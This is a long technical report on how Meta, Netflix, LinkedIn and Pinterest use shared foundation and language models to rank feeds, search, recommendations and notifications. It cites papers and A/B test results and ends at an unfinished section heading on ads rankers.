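Meta's organic rankers still appear to be separate, at least in part. In July 2026, Li reported the company's largest single improvement to Reels ranking, which came from a new architecture that uses more of a user's history. It raised Instagram sessions by 0.15%. Meta was "now bringing this to Feed", where early results looked similar. If one live ranker had served both surfaces, the improvement would probably have reached them together. It seems more likely that Reels and the feed have their own rankers and that engineers reuse good designs from one in the other.

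The Reels result is also an example of a company judging a change to one surface's ranking by an app-wide metric, in this case visits to Instagram.

The organic surfaces share information about posts, but this does not involve sharing model weights. A language model now analyses every public Reels and Feed post on Instagram for features such as topic and tone, and Meta can pass the results to its ranking, recommendation and moderation systems. Meta is extending this analysis to more surfaces on Facebook.

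The closest link so far between organic content and ads is the set of "user understanding models" that helped produce the July gains. They analyse what people do with both. Li said they improve users' experience and advertisers' results at the same time, but the figures Li gave for them concern ads. Meta has not explained which organic rankers use these models, or whether those rankers receive a shared embedding, a set of labels or something else.

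It is also unclear whether Meta has carried out Alison's plan. The time people spent watching video on Facebook rose by 9% in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Li attributed the increase in the United States and Canada to better ranking, but didn't say whether one model now ranks all of Facebook's video, or both video and the feed.

Notifications are the largest gap in what Meta has disclosed. The company's examples of surfaces that GEM covers are Facebook, Instagram, Reels and Stories, and it describes the planned joint model as one for "organic content and ads". A notification about a friend's new post could count as organic content, but Meta has not said whether the joint model will help decide when to send one.

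## How does Netflix use one model across its home page, search and other uses?

Netflix trains a central model on what members do across its app, but it mostly supplies inputs and components to other rankers. An older model, UniCoRn, is Netflix's clearest case of a single live ranker for several surfaces, ranking search results and some recommendations. In 2026 Netflix also tested two models, GenPage and GenRec, that could replace some of the specialized rankers.

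Netflix, like Meta, had built up specialized models. Rows such as "Continue Watching" and "Today's Top Picks for You" relied on them, according to Rath's *"Personalized" LLMs for Personalization @ Netflix*. Some models ranked only shows a member had not started, and others ranked shows the member was already watching. Feng recalls that around 2021, Netflix's engineers decided they could not keep building a new model for every new type of content and every new use.

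### One ranker for search and recommendations

*Joint Modeling of Search and Recommendations Via an Unified Contextual Recommender (UniCoRn)* (Bhattacharya, Ostuni and Lamkhede, 2024) describes one model that replaced several others. One of the old models ranked search results, another picked videos similar to the one a member had opened, and a third recommended titles on the search page before the member typed anything.

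UniCoRn predicts the probability that a member will engage with a candidate title. It uses facts about the title and five pieces of context: the member, the query, the country, the video or game the member has just opened, and the task. The task input identifies the product surface.

Some tasks lack one of the inputs. A search has no opened video, so UniCoRn gets an empty value for that input. A request for similar videos has no query, so the system uses the opened video's title as the query. For example, if a member opens a documentary called "Deep Ocean", UniCoRn gets the documentary as the opened video and "deep ocean" as the query. It can then use what it learned from people who typed those words to help choose similar videos.

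Bhattacharya and colleagues write that the shared model does better than models trained separately for each task, but they give no figures for this comparison, saying only that each task improved or stayed level after the tasks were combined in one model. The gains they do quantify, 7% for search and 10% for recommendations, came from adding personalization to UniCoRn and were measured offline. The streaming service Tubi has published a direct test of joint training for its own model, TubiFM.

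Personalizing search was difficult because Netflix updates the results after every keystroke. Without personalization, the system can compute the results for "dee" once and reuse them for many people. Netflix's engineers first grouped members into clusters, so that everyone in a cluster could share stored results. Later they gave UniCoRn the outputs of a separate recommendation model, and finally they built a pretrained model of users and titles into it and fine-tuned the two together. They also had to keep personal taste from overriding the query, so that a comedy fan who searches for a horror film still finds it.

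### How the foundation model learns from viewing

In March 2025 Netflix described a much larger model, trained on hundreds of billions of interactions from over 300 million users, according to ZenML's *Foundation Model for Personalized Recommendation at Scale*. Xu, Hsiao and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders*, report that Netflix now uses 2 trillion tokens in each training cycle. A token is the unit of input that a transformer processes. Here it represents an event, such as watching 50 minutes of a film, rather than a word or part of a word as in a language model.

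Netflix has to decide which of an event's many details to keep. Feng sorts them into when the event happened, where it happened and what the member did. "Where" includes the country, device, page and row, so the model, like Pinterest's PinFM, can distinguish a play that began in search from one that began on the home page.

The basic training task is to predict the next event, as a language model predicts the next word. But the order of events often matters less than the order of words. Someone who would enjoy two films equally may happen to watch one before the other, and a model trained only on the next event would count the second film as a wrong answer. Xu and colleagues therefore train the model to predict several valuable future events, each with a weight:

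weight = reward × 0.5^(hours until the event)

If the rewards are equal, a film watched an hour from now counts half as much as one watched immediately, and one watched three hours from now counts an eighth as much. The reward can depend, for example, on how long the member watched or whether they finished.

Training on five future events instead of only the next one also helps when Netflix stores a prediction and uses it later, by which time the member may have already watched the predicted title. Xu and colleagues measure accuracy by mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of 1 divided by the position of the right title, so a right title in fourth place scores 0.25. With predictions up to 48 hours old, training on five events raised MRR by 22% to 28%, depending on the task. With fresh predictions, it raised MRR by about 20% for tasks that depend on long-term taste but lowered it for tasks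 that depend on a member's latest actions or on timing.

Some histories are too long to process in full. Feng lists several remedies, including training on one stretch of a history at a time, comparing each event with only some of the others, and moving gradually to longer sequences.

The model normally learns an embedding for each title from members' behaviour. Nobody has watched a new title yet, so the model has to rely on written descriptions, labels from human editors, and links to other titles in a database. To prepare the model for new titles, Netflix sometimes replaces a familiar title's learned embedding with a generic one during training.

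### Where a larger model helps

Over about two and a half years, Netflix enlarged the model to around a billion parameters, and it kept improving. Xu and colleagues then asked which tasks would benefit from more. They trained backbones of different sizes on the same data and fitted a curve for each type of task:

P(N) = P₀ − (N / N₀)^(−a)

P(N) is the MRR with N parameters in the backbone, P₀ is the ceiling it approaches, and N₀ and a describe how quickly it approaches that ceiling. The ceiling was 0.311 for long-term taste, which still left room for improvement, and 0.604 for short-term engagement, which the largest model had almost reached. For behaviour that depends on the timing of events, such as the launch of a popular show, the curve gave a ceiling of 1.075. An MRR above 1 is impossible, but the result suggests that a large enough model could predict such behaviour very well.

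The next test ran on real requests from a million users for a week, without showing them the results. A model with a billion backbone parameters beat one with 2 million on all three types of task:

| Type of task | Gain in MRR |
|---|---|
| Long-term taste | 22.5% |
| Short-term engagement | 11.3% |
| Behaviour that depends on timing | 7.4% |

For titles missing from the model's vocabulary, the gain was 28.1%. The larger model also used the new training objective and the new treatment of unfamiliar titles, so size explains only part of these gains. Nobody saw the model's choices, so the test can't show whether people would have watched more. Xu and colleagues mention successful A/B tests of rankers that use the model, but give no figures.

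### How product teams use the model

Netflix retrains the foundation model from scratch every month and fine-tunes it every day, according to ZenML. Product teams can use the model in three ways. Netflix compares them but does not publish measurements of cost or speed.

| Use | Cost to the team | Latency | Staleness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored embeddings as inputs to a ranker | Low | Little added | Often up to a day, because a daily job refreshes them |
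| The model as a component of a ranker | High, since the team must prepare all its inputs and run a larger ranker | Higher, though the component runs only once per profile and request | No gap between the component's output and the ranking |
| A fine-tuned copy that ranks directly | Another model to maintain | The team has to tune it for each use | The copy ages until the team updates it |

Netflix recommends the component for important uses, where better results can justify the expense. A fine-tuned copy suits a row with its own logic, such as "Trending now", which may need to give extra weight to recent plays of popular titles. Fine-tuning also lets a team launch a new product without spending months building features by hand.

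Staleness hurts some tasks more than others. When Xu and colleagues simulated old outputs, MRR for short-term engagement fell by 31% after 24 hours and 41% after 48, while MRR for long-term taste changed by at most 4%. A daily embedding may therefore be good enough for choosing a row of films that suit someone's general taste, but not for predicting what they want to watch right now. Netflix has also built a system that updates embeddings during a session, but it can't run very large models.

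Whenever the central model changes, product teams have to deal with new embeddings that are incompatible with the old ones. *Orthogonal Low Rank Embedding Stabilization* (Zielnicki and Hsiao, 2025) gives the example of a ranker that learns from three months of data, with embeddings for 10 million users a day. If Netflix retrained the central model from scratch every day, it would have to recompute about 900 million embeddings daily to keep them compatible.

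Their solution uses a mathematical property of the scores. The model scores a title by multiplying the user's embedding and the title's embedding, number by number, and adding up the results. If you rotate both embeddings in the same way, the score stays the same. In matrix form, with titles T, users W and a rotation R:

(TR)(WR)ᵀ = T(RRᵀ)Wᵀ = TWᵀ

Two versions of the model can give much the same recommendations while their embeddings point in unrelated directions. After each retraining, Netflix puts the new embeddings into a standard form, finds the rotation that best lines up the title embeddings with their earlier positions, and applies the same rotation to the user embeddings. For models two weeks apart, this raised the average similarity between embeddings of the same user from 0.013 to 0.82, where 1 means the same direction.

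*Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (2026) describes a central store where Netflix keeps the embeddings. Netflix adds each new version next to the old one, so a team can switch when it is ready and switch back if its ranker gets worse. Many teams can therefore use improvements to the central model while keeping their final rankers separate.

Feng calls these rankers a "thinner layer" on top of the foundation model. Netflix still runs hundreds of models of various kinds, and those in production in May 2026 ranged from 100 million to 70 billion parameters, according to Maknikar's *Netflix AI Platform* (2026).

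### One model for the whole home page

*GenPage* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a single transformer to build the home page, where separate models previously chose the rows and the titles in them. The transformer takes a member's history and builds the page from left to right and top to bottom. It chooses a row, then the first few titles in that row one at a time, then fills the rest of the row in one step. Each choice can take the earlier ones into account.

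Rows on a page affect each other. For example, a "Continue Watching" row near the top often stops people from looking further. However, the version that Netflix tested live learned the value of each row and title separately. Netflix is developing another version that learns from a reward for the whole page. In offline tests, its pages became more varied, although the reward did not include variety. Netflix has not yet tested this version on members.

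In a two-week A/B test, the best GenPage variant raised Netflix's core engagement metric by 0.24%, one of the company's largest gains from an algorithm in recent years, and cut the time to serve a page by 20%. The model still chose from rows and titles that the existing system had selected. It also changed the mix of what people saw, such as the balance between new and older titles, in ways Netflix had not intended.

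GenPage combines the models behind one surface into a single model, but it does not combine different surfaces. Wang and colleagues trained it from scratch rather than fine-tuning the foundation model. With about 200 million parameters, it is small enough to generate pages while members wait.

### GenRec

*GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) describes a ranker built on a language model. Like LinkedIn's 360Brew, it takes a member's history and situation as text, including the surface, the device and the time of day. The model processes this text once and condenses it into an embedding. A prediction head then combines this embedding with the embedding of each title to score the whole catalogue, so the model can't recommend a film that Netflix doesn't have. This also takes less computation than generating a list of titles word by word.

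Netflix trains the model in two phases. First, it adapts an open-source language model to its catalogue and its members' behaviour. Other applications can also use the resulting general model, which Netflix updates fairly rarely. In the second phase, which Netflix repeats more often, the model learns to rank using examples written like short conversations. Each example has a message with the member's history and a task, and a reply with what the member did. The model learns to rank the titles that members valued. It also learns to predict the text itself, which helps preserve its language ability.

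Both phases helped in offline tests. Starting from Netflix's adapted model improved ranking by 10% to 20% over starting from an ordinary open-source model. The second phase added another 35% to 50% when the adapted model was fresh, and about 80% two weeks later. The gain grew partly because the first-phase model had become outdated.

Li and colleagues also cut a typical prompt from about 5,000 tokens to 1,700, with almost no loss of accuracy, by leaving out very short plays and summarizing binges instead of listing every episode. This reduced the cost of serving GenRec to about a third.

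GenRec beat Netflix's established ranker by 1.6% in offline MRR, using about one-fortieth as many labelled examples in the second phase. That comparison leaves out the first phase's data, so it doesn't mean that GenRec needs less data overall. In a four-week A/B test on about 10% of traffic, GenRec raised Netflix's core online metric by 0.006%, a tiny but statistically significant gain. GenPage's gain of 0.24% was 40 times as large, though the two papers may not use the same metric.

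The A/B test covered "key batch-compute surfaces", presumably places where Netflix can prepare rankings in advance. Li and colleagues call GenRec a first step and do not say that it has replaced the established ranker. They intend its ranked list to be reused on various surfaces and fed into other systems, so other rankers could remain even after a wider launch. Like Meta's figures for GEM, the test result does not isolate the effect of learning across surfaces.

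### What Netflix optimizes

A subscription service has less reason than an ad-funded feed to maximize viewing time. A feed can show more ads to someone who stays longer, but a Netflix member on an ad-free plan pays the same monthly fee for ten hours of viewing as for forty. Keeping that member subscribed matters more than increasing their hours. Netflix also sells a plan with ads, where extra viewing can bring in more revenue.

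Li and colleagues define GenRec's goal as long-term "member utility", a stand-in for satisfaction and retention. Retention takes too long to measure for everyday training, so Netflix uses other models to estimate which actions predict it. GenRec's training gives more weight to plays that tend to bring members back, lead them to explore more of the catalogue or keep them engaged over time. The training also adjusts the balance between films, games, live events and other content to suit business goals.

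Netflix still infers much of this satisfaction from viewing. GenPage's reward system gives a higher reward for a series watched in one night than for ten minutes of a film, and a negative reward when someone abandons a title. However, Li and colleagues warn that a ranker trained on raw behaviour might favour binge-watching over discovery. A reward for bringing people back is a goal for the whole service, because it also counts what happens after they leave the page.

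## Can one language model do all of LinkedIn's ranking?

LinkedIn's language model 360Brew handles many prediction tasks and can rank items for surfaces it wasn't trained on. But LinkedIn's papers describe a different model ranking the feed, although some web pages claim that 360Brew now does this. The papers from 2025 and 2026 describe separate models for finding posts, ranking them, running searches and choosing notifications.

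A small team built 360Brew in nine months, and LinkedIn presented it in January 2025. It is a decoder, the type of transformer that most chatbots use, and it predicts the next piece of text from everything before it. Sanjabi and Firooz, who worked on it, hoped that LinkedIn could launch a new surface by writing a prompt instead of building a ranker. They also wanted members to be able to say in plain words what they would like to see in their feed.

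### How a prompt becomes a ranking score

360Brew's prompts contain an instruction, the member's profile, some past actions, a candidate item and a question. For a job recommendation, the prompt might look like this invented example:

> Predict whether the member will apply for the job below.
>
> Profile: intensive care nurse in Leeds, eight years' experience, teaches first aid.
>
> Past actions, oldest first: applied for "Senior nurse, critical care"; ignored "Night nurse, private clinic"; liked a post about training new nurses.
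>
> Job: "Clinical educator, intensive care", Leeds, full time.
>
> Will the member apply? Answer yes or no.

The last of the past actions comes from the feed, and it may be the best clue that this nurse would like to teach.

Behdin, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient AI in Practice*, write the prediction as a conditional probability. For one candidate, it is:

P(iₜ | task, m, (e₁, i₁), …, (eₜ₋₁, iₜ₋₁), eₜ)

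Here m is the member, each e is an item such as a job or a post, and each i is what the member did with it. The task is the written instruction, so engineers only have to change the text for a new task, whereas in a ranker with separate heads they have to add a new head.

The model has to produce just one token, "yes" or "no". A language model gives every possible next token a score before it picks one, and the scores of the two answers can be turned into a probability:

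P(yes) = e^(score of yes) / (e^(score of yes) + e^(score of no))

If "yes" scores 1 and "no" scores 3, the probability of "yes" is about 0.12. Small differences between candidates matter, so Firooz's team kept the model's last layer in 32-bit numbers and used 8-bit numbers elsewhere to save computation. A common 8-bit format would round 0.050 and 0.052 to the same value, so two different jobs would tie.

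Adding more of a member's history to the prompt improved predictions up to a point, then made them worse. Sanjabi thinks the older actions were still informative but the model handled very long prompts poorly. The team also tried selecting the past items most similar to the item being ranked, but listing the actions in chronological order was good enough for most uses.

### How LinkedIn trained it

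Sanjabi and Firooz's team began with an open-source language model that could already do the task a little without further training. They adjusted its size, continued its training, and then fine-tuned it on many prediction tasks written as instructions. The data came mainly from LinkedIn and excluded members in the European Union. Performance improved with more data and larger models.

360Brew's lead over LinkedIn's production models was largest for members with little history, and it grew as the groups tested narrowed from, for example, members with fewer than 100 recorded interactions to those with fewer than five. Sanjabi attributes this to the language model's general knowledge. A language model has already learned from ordinary text that people who apply for "critical care" jobs may also want "intensive care" jobs, while a ranker that identifies items only by number has to learn this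 from behaviour.

### Ranking a surface it has never seen

Suppose LinkedIn adds a weekly email that suggests courses. Normally, it would have to send the emails for a while, record what people click and train a ranker on the results. With 360Brew, it could describe the email in a prompt and rank courses from the first week.

Sanjabi and Firooz tested this idea on four tasks from surfaces they had left out of 360Brew's training. 360Brew matched or beat at least some of the production models for those tasks, which were trained on data from their own surfaces. Those models are much harder to beat than an untrained model or a list of popular items.

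However, these tests measured prediction quality and were not live experiments. Sanjabi gave no figures when presenting the differences, and the tests covered only four tasks. An audience member asked how the team could know the model would work on the next five. Firooz answered that the team keeps checking it on 50 to 60 benchmarks, some of which use LinkedIn tasks left out of training.

The surfaces were also new only in a limited sense. They belonged to the same company, had the same kinds of members and profiles, and probably showed items much like those on other surfaces. A nurse's interest in teaching helps rank items in an email as well as in the feed. The test therefore measures how well the model applies known interests in a new place more than how well it predicts a new kind of behaviour. It is also unclear whether the prompts included members' past actions on the "unseen" surface,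 which would not exist for a really new one.

Some surfaces need accurate click predictions as well as good ordering. A model may correctly predict which course a member would prefer, but without data from a new email that suggests courses, it can't easily predict whether people will click on 1% or 5% of the suggestions. AUC measures only ordering, so it would not show an error in the predicted click rate. That error would matter if LinkedIn used a threshold to decide whether to send the email. People would also still have to choose which items to rank and the weights in any value formula.

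### Making the model small enough to use

LinkedIn's full-size model, with 150 billion parameters, needs too much computation to run while members wait. Firooz describes recommendation systems that get tens of thousands of requests a second and have at most about half a second to answer each one. The team therefore uses the large model as a teacher for smaller ones. They also tried training a small model directly, but it didn't work as well.

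Behdin and colleagues measured the difference with two sizes of student model. The figures are changes in average AUC relative to the large model:

| Student's size | Trained only on recorded outcomes | Trained mainly on the teacher's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | −0.62% | −0.06% |
| 3 billion parameters | −1.21% | −0.15% |

Distillation thus closed about nine-tenths of the gap between each student and the teacher. ByteDance's students kept a much smaller share of their teacher's gain. LinkedIn's students may do better partly because they get the same text as the teacher.

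The team then pruned the 3-billion-parameter model by removing the parts that contribute least. Cutting it to 2.4 billion parameters in one step lowered AUC by 0.12%, even after more distillation. When they made the same cut in two smaller steps, with distillation after each, AUC did not fall. They next removed half of its attention heads, which relate different pieces of the text to each other. AUC dropped by 1.07%, but another round of distillation restored it. If these small changes add up, the final model, with 2.1 billion parameters, was about 0.1% worse than the original.

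Those numbers cover only tasks that the models had trained on, so we can't tell from them whether a small student can still rank a surface it has never seen. Firooz found that models built small lacked the capacity for LinkedIn's more complicated tasks, so a small student might lose some of the ability to follow new instructions even if it does well on familiar ones. This gap matters because a live surface would need a small version.

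LinkedIn also saved computation by scoring many candidates together. If a member has 500 candidate jobs, the member's profile and history are the same for all of them, so the system can process that text once. It then scores the 500 jobs in a single pass, blocking the connections between them so that one job's description can't affect another's score. Together with the other improvements, this cut the waiting time by a factor of seven and let each processor handle 30 times as many requests.

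By early 2025, LinkedIn had put small versions of the model into an A/B test. Behdin and colleagues don't say which product surface the test covered or report its result.

### What ranks the feed

Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, the engineers who built LinkedIn's new feed ranker, describe it in *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking*. The ranker, Feed SR, is not a language model. It had served most of the feed's traffic for more than three months when they wrote the paper, which they published at a conference in November 2026. Their account contradicts Lecocq's claim, in *Reverse-Engineering LinkedIn's 360Brew From Their Engineering Blog*, that LinkedIn replaced its feed ranking system in 2026 with a single 150-billion-parameter model, 360Brew.

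LinkedIn tried a language model first. Hertel and colleagues call it the "LLM-Ranker" rather than 360Brew, but it used prompts in much the same way. Its offline results were promising, but it never beat the existing ranker in live tests.

The LLM-Ranker's main weakness was ranking posts from a member's own network. It did well on suggested posts from strangers, where the topic matters a lot. But people often read a post because they know the author, and the engineers found it hard to express the strength of a relationship in a prompt. The model also made poor use of numbers written as text, such as a post's like count. Each post took hundreds of tokens, so a member's history could take tens of thousands of tokens.

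Feed SR needs only two tokens per post, one for the post and one for what the member did with it. It processes these in chronological order, like the Meta model from Zhai and colleagues that it is based on. Its history covers up to 1,000 posts the member saw in the feed. After the transformer processes the history, the system adds information such as each candidate post's popularity and how often the member has engaged with its author. A small network then predicts actions such as liking, commenting or reading for a long time, and a value formula combines the predictions.

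This design let LinkedIn drop about 80% of the old ranker's hand-built features. LinkedIn had to keep the popularity figures, because a member's own history can't show that a post is suddenly popular with everyone else. Including them raised AUC for long reading by 2.5%.

In live tests against the old ranker, Feed SR raised time spent by 2.10% and the number of likes, comments and reshares by 3.52%. The gains were largest for people who visit every day, while new members showed no significant change. Feed SR also used about 30% less energy for each post it scored.

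Language models still help when members have short histories. A separate language model with 0.6 billion parameters turns each member's profile into an embedding that Feed SR uses. This raised AUC by more than 2% for members with fewer than ten recorded actions, which fits Sanjabi's results for 360Brew.

Feed SR moves away from using one model for everything. It learns from a history of feed posts, so it could use the nurse's like from the earlier prompt but not the job applications. Its live gains are among the clearest LinkedIn has published, and they came from a better model of one surface. But LinkedIn compared Feed SR with an older ranker, not with a version that also learned from job searches, so the gains don't rule out that data from other surfaces would help.

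### The language model that finds posts for the feed

The confusion about 360Brew probably comes partly from the stage before ranking, where a language model did replace several older systems. *Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed using Causal Language Models* (Ramanujam, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) describes how that model finds suggested posts from outside a member's network. The AI conference AAAI published the paper in March 2026.

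LinkedIn's engineers started with a 3-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 rather than 360Brew. The same model turns a member's profile and past activity into one embedding and each post into another. The system then looks up the posts whose embeddings are closest to the member's, much as a two-tower network does, and can search hundreds of millions of posts in under 50 milliseconds. When a member reacts to something, their embedding changes within 30 minutes.

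Ramanujam and colleagues measured what share of the final ranker's highest-ranked posts also appeared in the retrieval model's top ten. Random choice found 7% of them, Llama without extra training found 24%, and the fine-tuned model found 42%. General knowledge about language therefore helped considerably, and training on LinkedIn's data improved the result further.

As with the LLM-Ranker, large numbers caused problems. When the prompts contained raw popularity counts, a post's closeness to a member was barely related to its popularity. The engineers then added popularity as a percentage from 1 to 100 and shortened the posts. With both changes, the model found 18.4% of the ranker's top posts in a smaller test, up from 15.8%.

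In an A/B test that used the same ranker in both groups, the new retrieval model raised the number of members who engaged with the feed each day by 0.2% and revenue by 0.8%. Among members with few connections, revenue rose by 3.29%. However, the model did not retrieve posts from members' connections, which make up most of what people see in the feed.

LinkedIn described both stages in an engineering post on 12 March 2026. PPC Land's *LinkedIn rebuilds its feed from scratch with LLMs and GPU powered ranking* (2026) explains that the language model replaced a set of independent retrieval systems. VentureBeat's *How LinkedIn replaced five feed retrieval systems with one LLM model* quotes the post on a separate ranking model, the "Generative Recommender", which processes more than a thousand of a member's past interactions. This model is presumably Feed SR under another name.

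### Search and other surfaces

LinkedIn's job search and people search share a system in which a small language model ranks the final candidate results, according to *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (2026). Search suits a language model better than the feed does because the query and the job description are already text, and a close match in meaning matters more than being friends with the author.

The amount of computation required was still a serious obstacle. According to *MixLM* (2025), LinkedIn's job search has to score about 3.15 million items a second. A typical job description is 900 tokens long, so the model would have to process nearly 3 billion tokens of job descriptions every second. LinkedIn shortened the descriptions and used a language model for a limited share of searches, but the prompts were still too long for a full launch. *MixLM* proposes a prompt that mixes text with embeddings,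 which take up much less space.

Notifications also have their own model, though it learns from the feed and jobs as well, according to *Large Scalable Cross-Domain Graph Neural Networks for Personalized Notification at LinkedIn* (2025). In October 2026, *PAIR* described another system, which suggests people to LinkedIn's paying subscribers. It uses a language model to turn profiles into embeddings and represents what a subscriber currently wants by the profiles they clicked most recently. A small descendant of 360Brew may be running on some surface, but LinkedIn's engineers have continued to build specialized systems, often with a language model as one component.

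## How far has Pinterest joined its feed, search, ads and notifications?

Pinterest has merged the early stages of its recommendation funnels more than the late ones. In mid-2026, the home feed, search, related items and notifications still had separate rankers, although two of them contained copies of the same pretrained backbone. Pinterest has also trained all four rankers towards a partly shared objective.

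Pinterest is an app for finding and saving images, called Pins, which people collect on boards. Its Home Feed suggests Pins when someone opens the app, and Related Pins appear when they tap one. Ads appear on both surfaces and in search results.

### One backbone inside two rankers

PinFM, the backbone that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, has more than 20 billion parameters. Nearly all of them are in a table of embeddings for Pins, and the transformer that processes a user's history is far smaller. The table has eight parts, each with 80 million rows of 32 numbers, or about 20.5 billion in total. Each Pin gets one row in each part. There can be billions of Pins, so many have to share a row in any given part, but two Pins are unlikely to share rows in all eight.

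Pinterest pretrained PinFM on two years of user activity from several surfaces. At each point in a user's history, it trained the model to distinguish a Pin that the user later engaged with from a batch of other Pins. Like Netflix, Pinterest trained the model to predict several future events, because people switch between interests.

The Home Feed and Related Pins rankers start from the same pretrained model, PinFM, but each fine-tunes its own copy along with the rest of the ranker. The copy's learning rate is about a tenth of the ranker's, so that the surface's data doesn't overwrite what PinFM learned in pretraining. Chen and colleagues tested whether the Home Feed needed fine-tuning by measuring how often users saved the top three Pins. PinFM improved this measure by 3.76% with fine-tuning. With the pretrained weights frozen, the improvement was only 0.10%, and users hid more of the top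 Pins.

Like Meta's GEM, PinFM predicts better when it processes the candidate together with the history, so Pinterest adds the candidate to the end of the history. But this seems to require reprocessing the whole history for each candidate. With 256 past events and 1,000 candidates, the model would have to process 257,000 items.

Pinterest avoids most of this work by processing the history once for all candidates, as LinkedIn did for job recommendations. It can do this because PinFM interprets each event using only earlier events, so adding a candidate at the end doesn't change the results for the history. The model therefore processes 1,256 items instead of 257,000. In practice, it could serve seven times as many requests and train three times as fast.

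The live tests compared each ranker with its previous version:

| Change in | Home Feed ranker | Related Pins ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Saves on the surface | +2.60% | +2.09% |
| Saves across Pinterest | +1.20% | +0.72% |
| Saves of new Pins | +5.70% | −0.82% |

The difference in the last row arises because Pinterest could choose, for each surface, whether to add fixes for new Pins. PinFM identifies a Pin mainly by its ID, so it has little information about a new one. In offline tests on the Home Feed, an early version did 24% worse than the old ranker on Pins less than a week old. Pinterest then replaced a tenth of the candidates' IDs with random ones during training, made the ranker rely less on PinFM for new Pins, and added an embedding that doesn't depend on the Pin's ID. Together, these changes turned the 24% loss into a 12% gain. Pinterest didn't make them for Related Pins because it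 considered the small loss there acceptable.

The old rankers already used a transformer for recent activity, but it had less than 0.2% as many parameters as PinFM. The tests therefore don't show how much of the benefit came from learning from several surfaces and how much came from using a much larger model.

### PinRec and a goal that engineers can change

*PinRec* (Agarwal, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a transformer for the retrieval stage. It generates several embeddings for a user, each a prediction of a Pin the user might want next, and the system then looks up the Pins closest to each embedding. The user's history combines searches with Pins the user saved or clicked on, and each event includes the surface where it happened. On the search page, the current query becomes the last event in the history.

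The last part of the network also takes the desired outcome as an input:

embedding of the next Pin = O(h, outcome, surface)

Here h is the model's summary of the history and O is the network's output layers. During training, the outcome is what the user did. If someone saved a photo of a tent, the model has to predict that photo given the outcome "save". It learns to make separate predictions for the next Pin a user will save and the next one they will click on. When PinRec serves users, the outcome isn't known yet, so engineers choose which outcomes to give the model and how many Pins to retrieve for each.

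Suppose the Home Feed needs 1,000 candidates. If engineers allot 60% of them to saves, 20% to clicks and the rest to other actions, the system looks up 600 Pins near the "save" embeddings and 200 near the "click" embeddings. To favour clicks instead, an engineer can change those two percentages without retraining anything.

Pinterest tested five such splits on live users, with the share for saves ranging from zero to 80%. As engineers moved the budget from clicks to saves, people clicked on fewer of PinRec's suggestions and saved more of them. In offline tests, too, asking for clicks that lead to an outside website made the model 6.2% better at finding Pins that produced them, while asking for any other action made it much worse at this.

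PinRec's weights can predict many outcomes, and the input determines which ones the system targets. Two surfaces could therefore use the same weights for different goals, such as saves in the Home Feed and clicks in Related Pins. A value formula also lets people set a goal outside the model, but PinRec's budget takes effect earlier, when the system selects which Pins to consider.

Engineers can use this control only to request outcomes that the model has learned, which are single actions such as a save or a click. To request Pins that bring a user back next week, they would first have to record that outcome and train the model on it. A separate ranker also sorts PinRec's suggestions together with those of other retrieval systems, so a Home Feed budget that strongly favours saves may achieve little if the ranker's formula favours clicks.

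PinRec improved all three surfaces where Pinterest tested it:

| Surface | Version of PinRec | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Home Feed | Outcome as an input, several predictions at once | Sessions with at least one action +0.28%, time spent +0.55% |
| Search | No outcome input | Saves from search +4.21%, searches that met the user's need +2.27% |
| Related Pins | Outcome as an input | Sessions with at least one action +0.26%, time spent +0.30% |

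The Home Feed figures probably make the model look slightly better than it is. For each version of the model, Agarwal and colleagues reported whichever of five budget splits gave the most sessions with an action, and the best of five results is usually partly luck. They don't describe any separate fine-tuning for each surface, but Search used a version without the outcome input, so the three surfaces did not all run the same network in these tests.

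PinRec also connects ordinary search with advertising. Pinterest used the embeddings from PinRec's search version to find shopping ads, which raised purchases and similar actions in the United States by 1.87% and cut what advertisers paid for each by 1.83%. As with GEM at Meta, people's activity on unpaid content helps choose ads, but PinRec uses the same embeddings to retrieve both unpaid content and ads.

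### Joining retrieval and ranking

UniPinRec, a successor to PinRec, merges two stages of the funnel. Retrieval and ranking models commonly process the same user's history separately, each with its own large transformer. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *UniPinRec*, describe a model that does this once for both stages:

1. The transformer processes the user's history and generates embeddings for retrieval.
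2. The system looks up two or three times as many Pins as it needs.
3. The ranking part reads the saved results of the first step from the processor's memory and predicts what the user would do with each Pin.
4. The system sends the best candidates, fewer than 3,000, to the existing final ranker.

Retrieval and ranking had needed different input formats because a retrieval model can learn from a plain list of Pins, while a ranker also has to predict actions. Meta's ranker from Zhai and colleagues places each action after its item, which doubles the length of the history. UniPinRec instead attaches each action to its item. During training, it hides a fifth of the past actions and learns to predict them. The actions for new candidates are always hidden, since they haven't happened yet.

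Training the model on retrieval and ranking together made it score about 3.7% higher on the top-three ranking measure than the same design trained only to rank, and it was as good at retrieval as PinRec. This is evidence for merging the two stages. It doesn't show whether merging surfaces helps, because the training and test data all came from Board More Ideas, the surface that suggests Pins for a user's board.

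In a live test on that surface, UniPinRec raised saves by 0.95%, and saves across Pinterest rose by 0.08%. In a second test, it chose which Pins to recommend in notifications. People opened 0.91% more push notifications, and users who had stopped visiting opened 1.72% more. Saves from notifications rose by 3.84%, and the number of weekly users rose by 0.09%. Pinterest has treated how many notifications to send as a separate problem.

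These gains are much smaller than those on recorded data, where UniPinRec beat Pinterest's production ranker by nearly 15% on the top-three measure. Li and colleagues warn that the final ranker dilutes such gains by sorting the candidates again. If UniPinRec puts a tent first and the final ranker puts it fortieth, the user may never see it. UniPinRec therefore influences which Pins reach the final ranker but has little effect on their final order. Replacing the final ranker directly might achieve more.

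The live tests also can't show that a joint model recommends better than two separate ones. In the control group, PinRec sent its candidates to the later stages without the extra ranking step. Adding a separate small ranker at that step might have raised saves just as much.

The case for the merger is stronger on efficiency. UniPinRec cut waiting time by 11.1% and handled 63.6% more requests on the same hardware budget than separate retrieval and ranking models did. Part of this gain came from a faster way of computing the transformer's comparisons, which separate models could also use. Reusing the history saved more, and by itself made the ranking step about 2.4 times as fast.

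### One early ranker for ads

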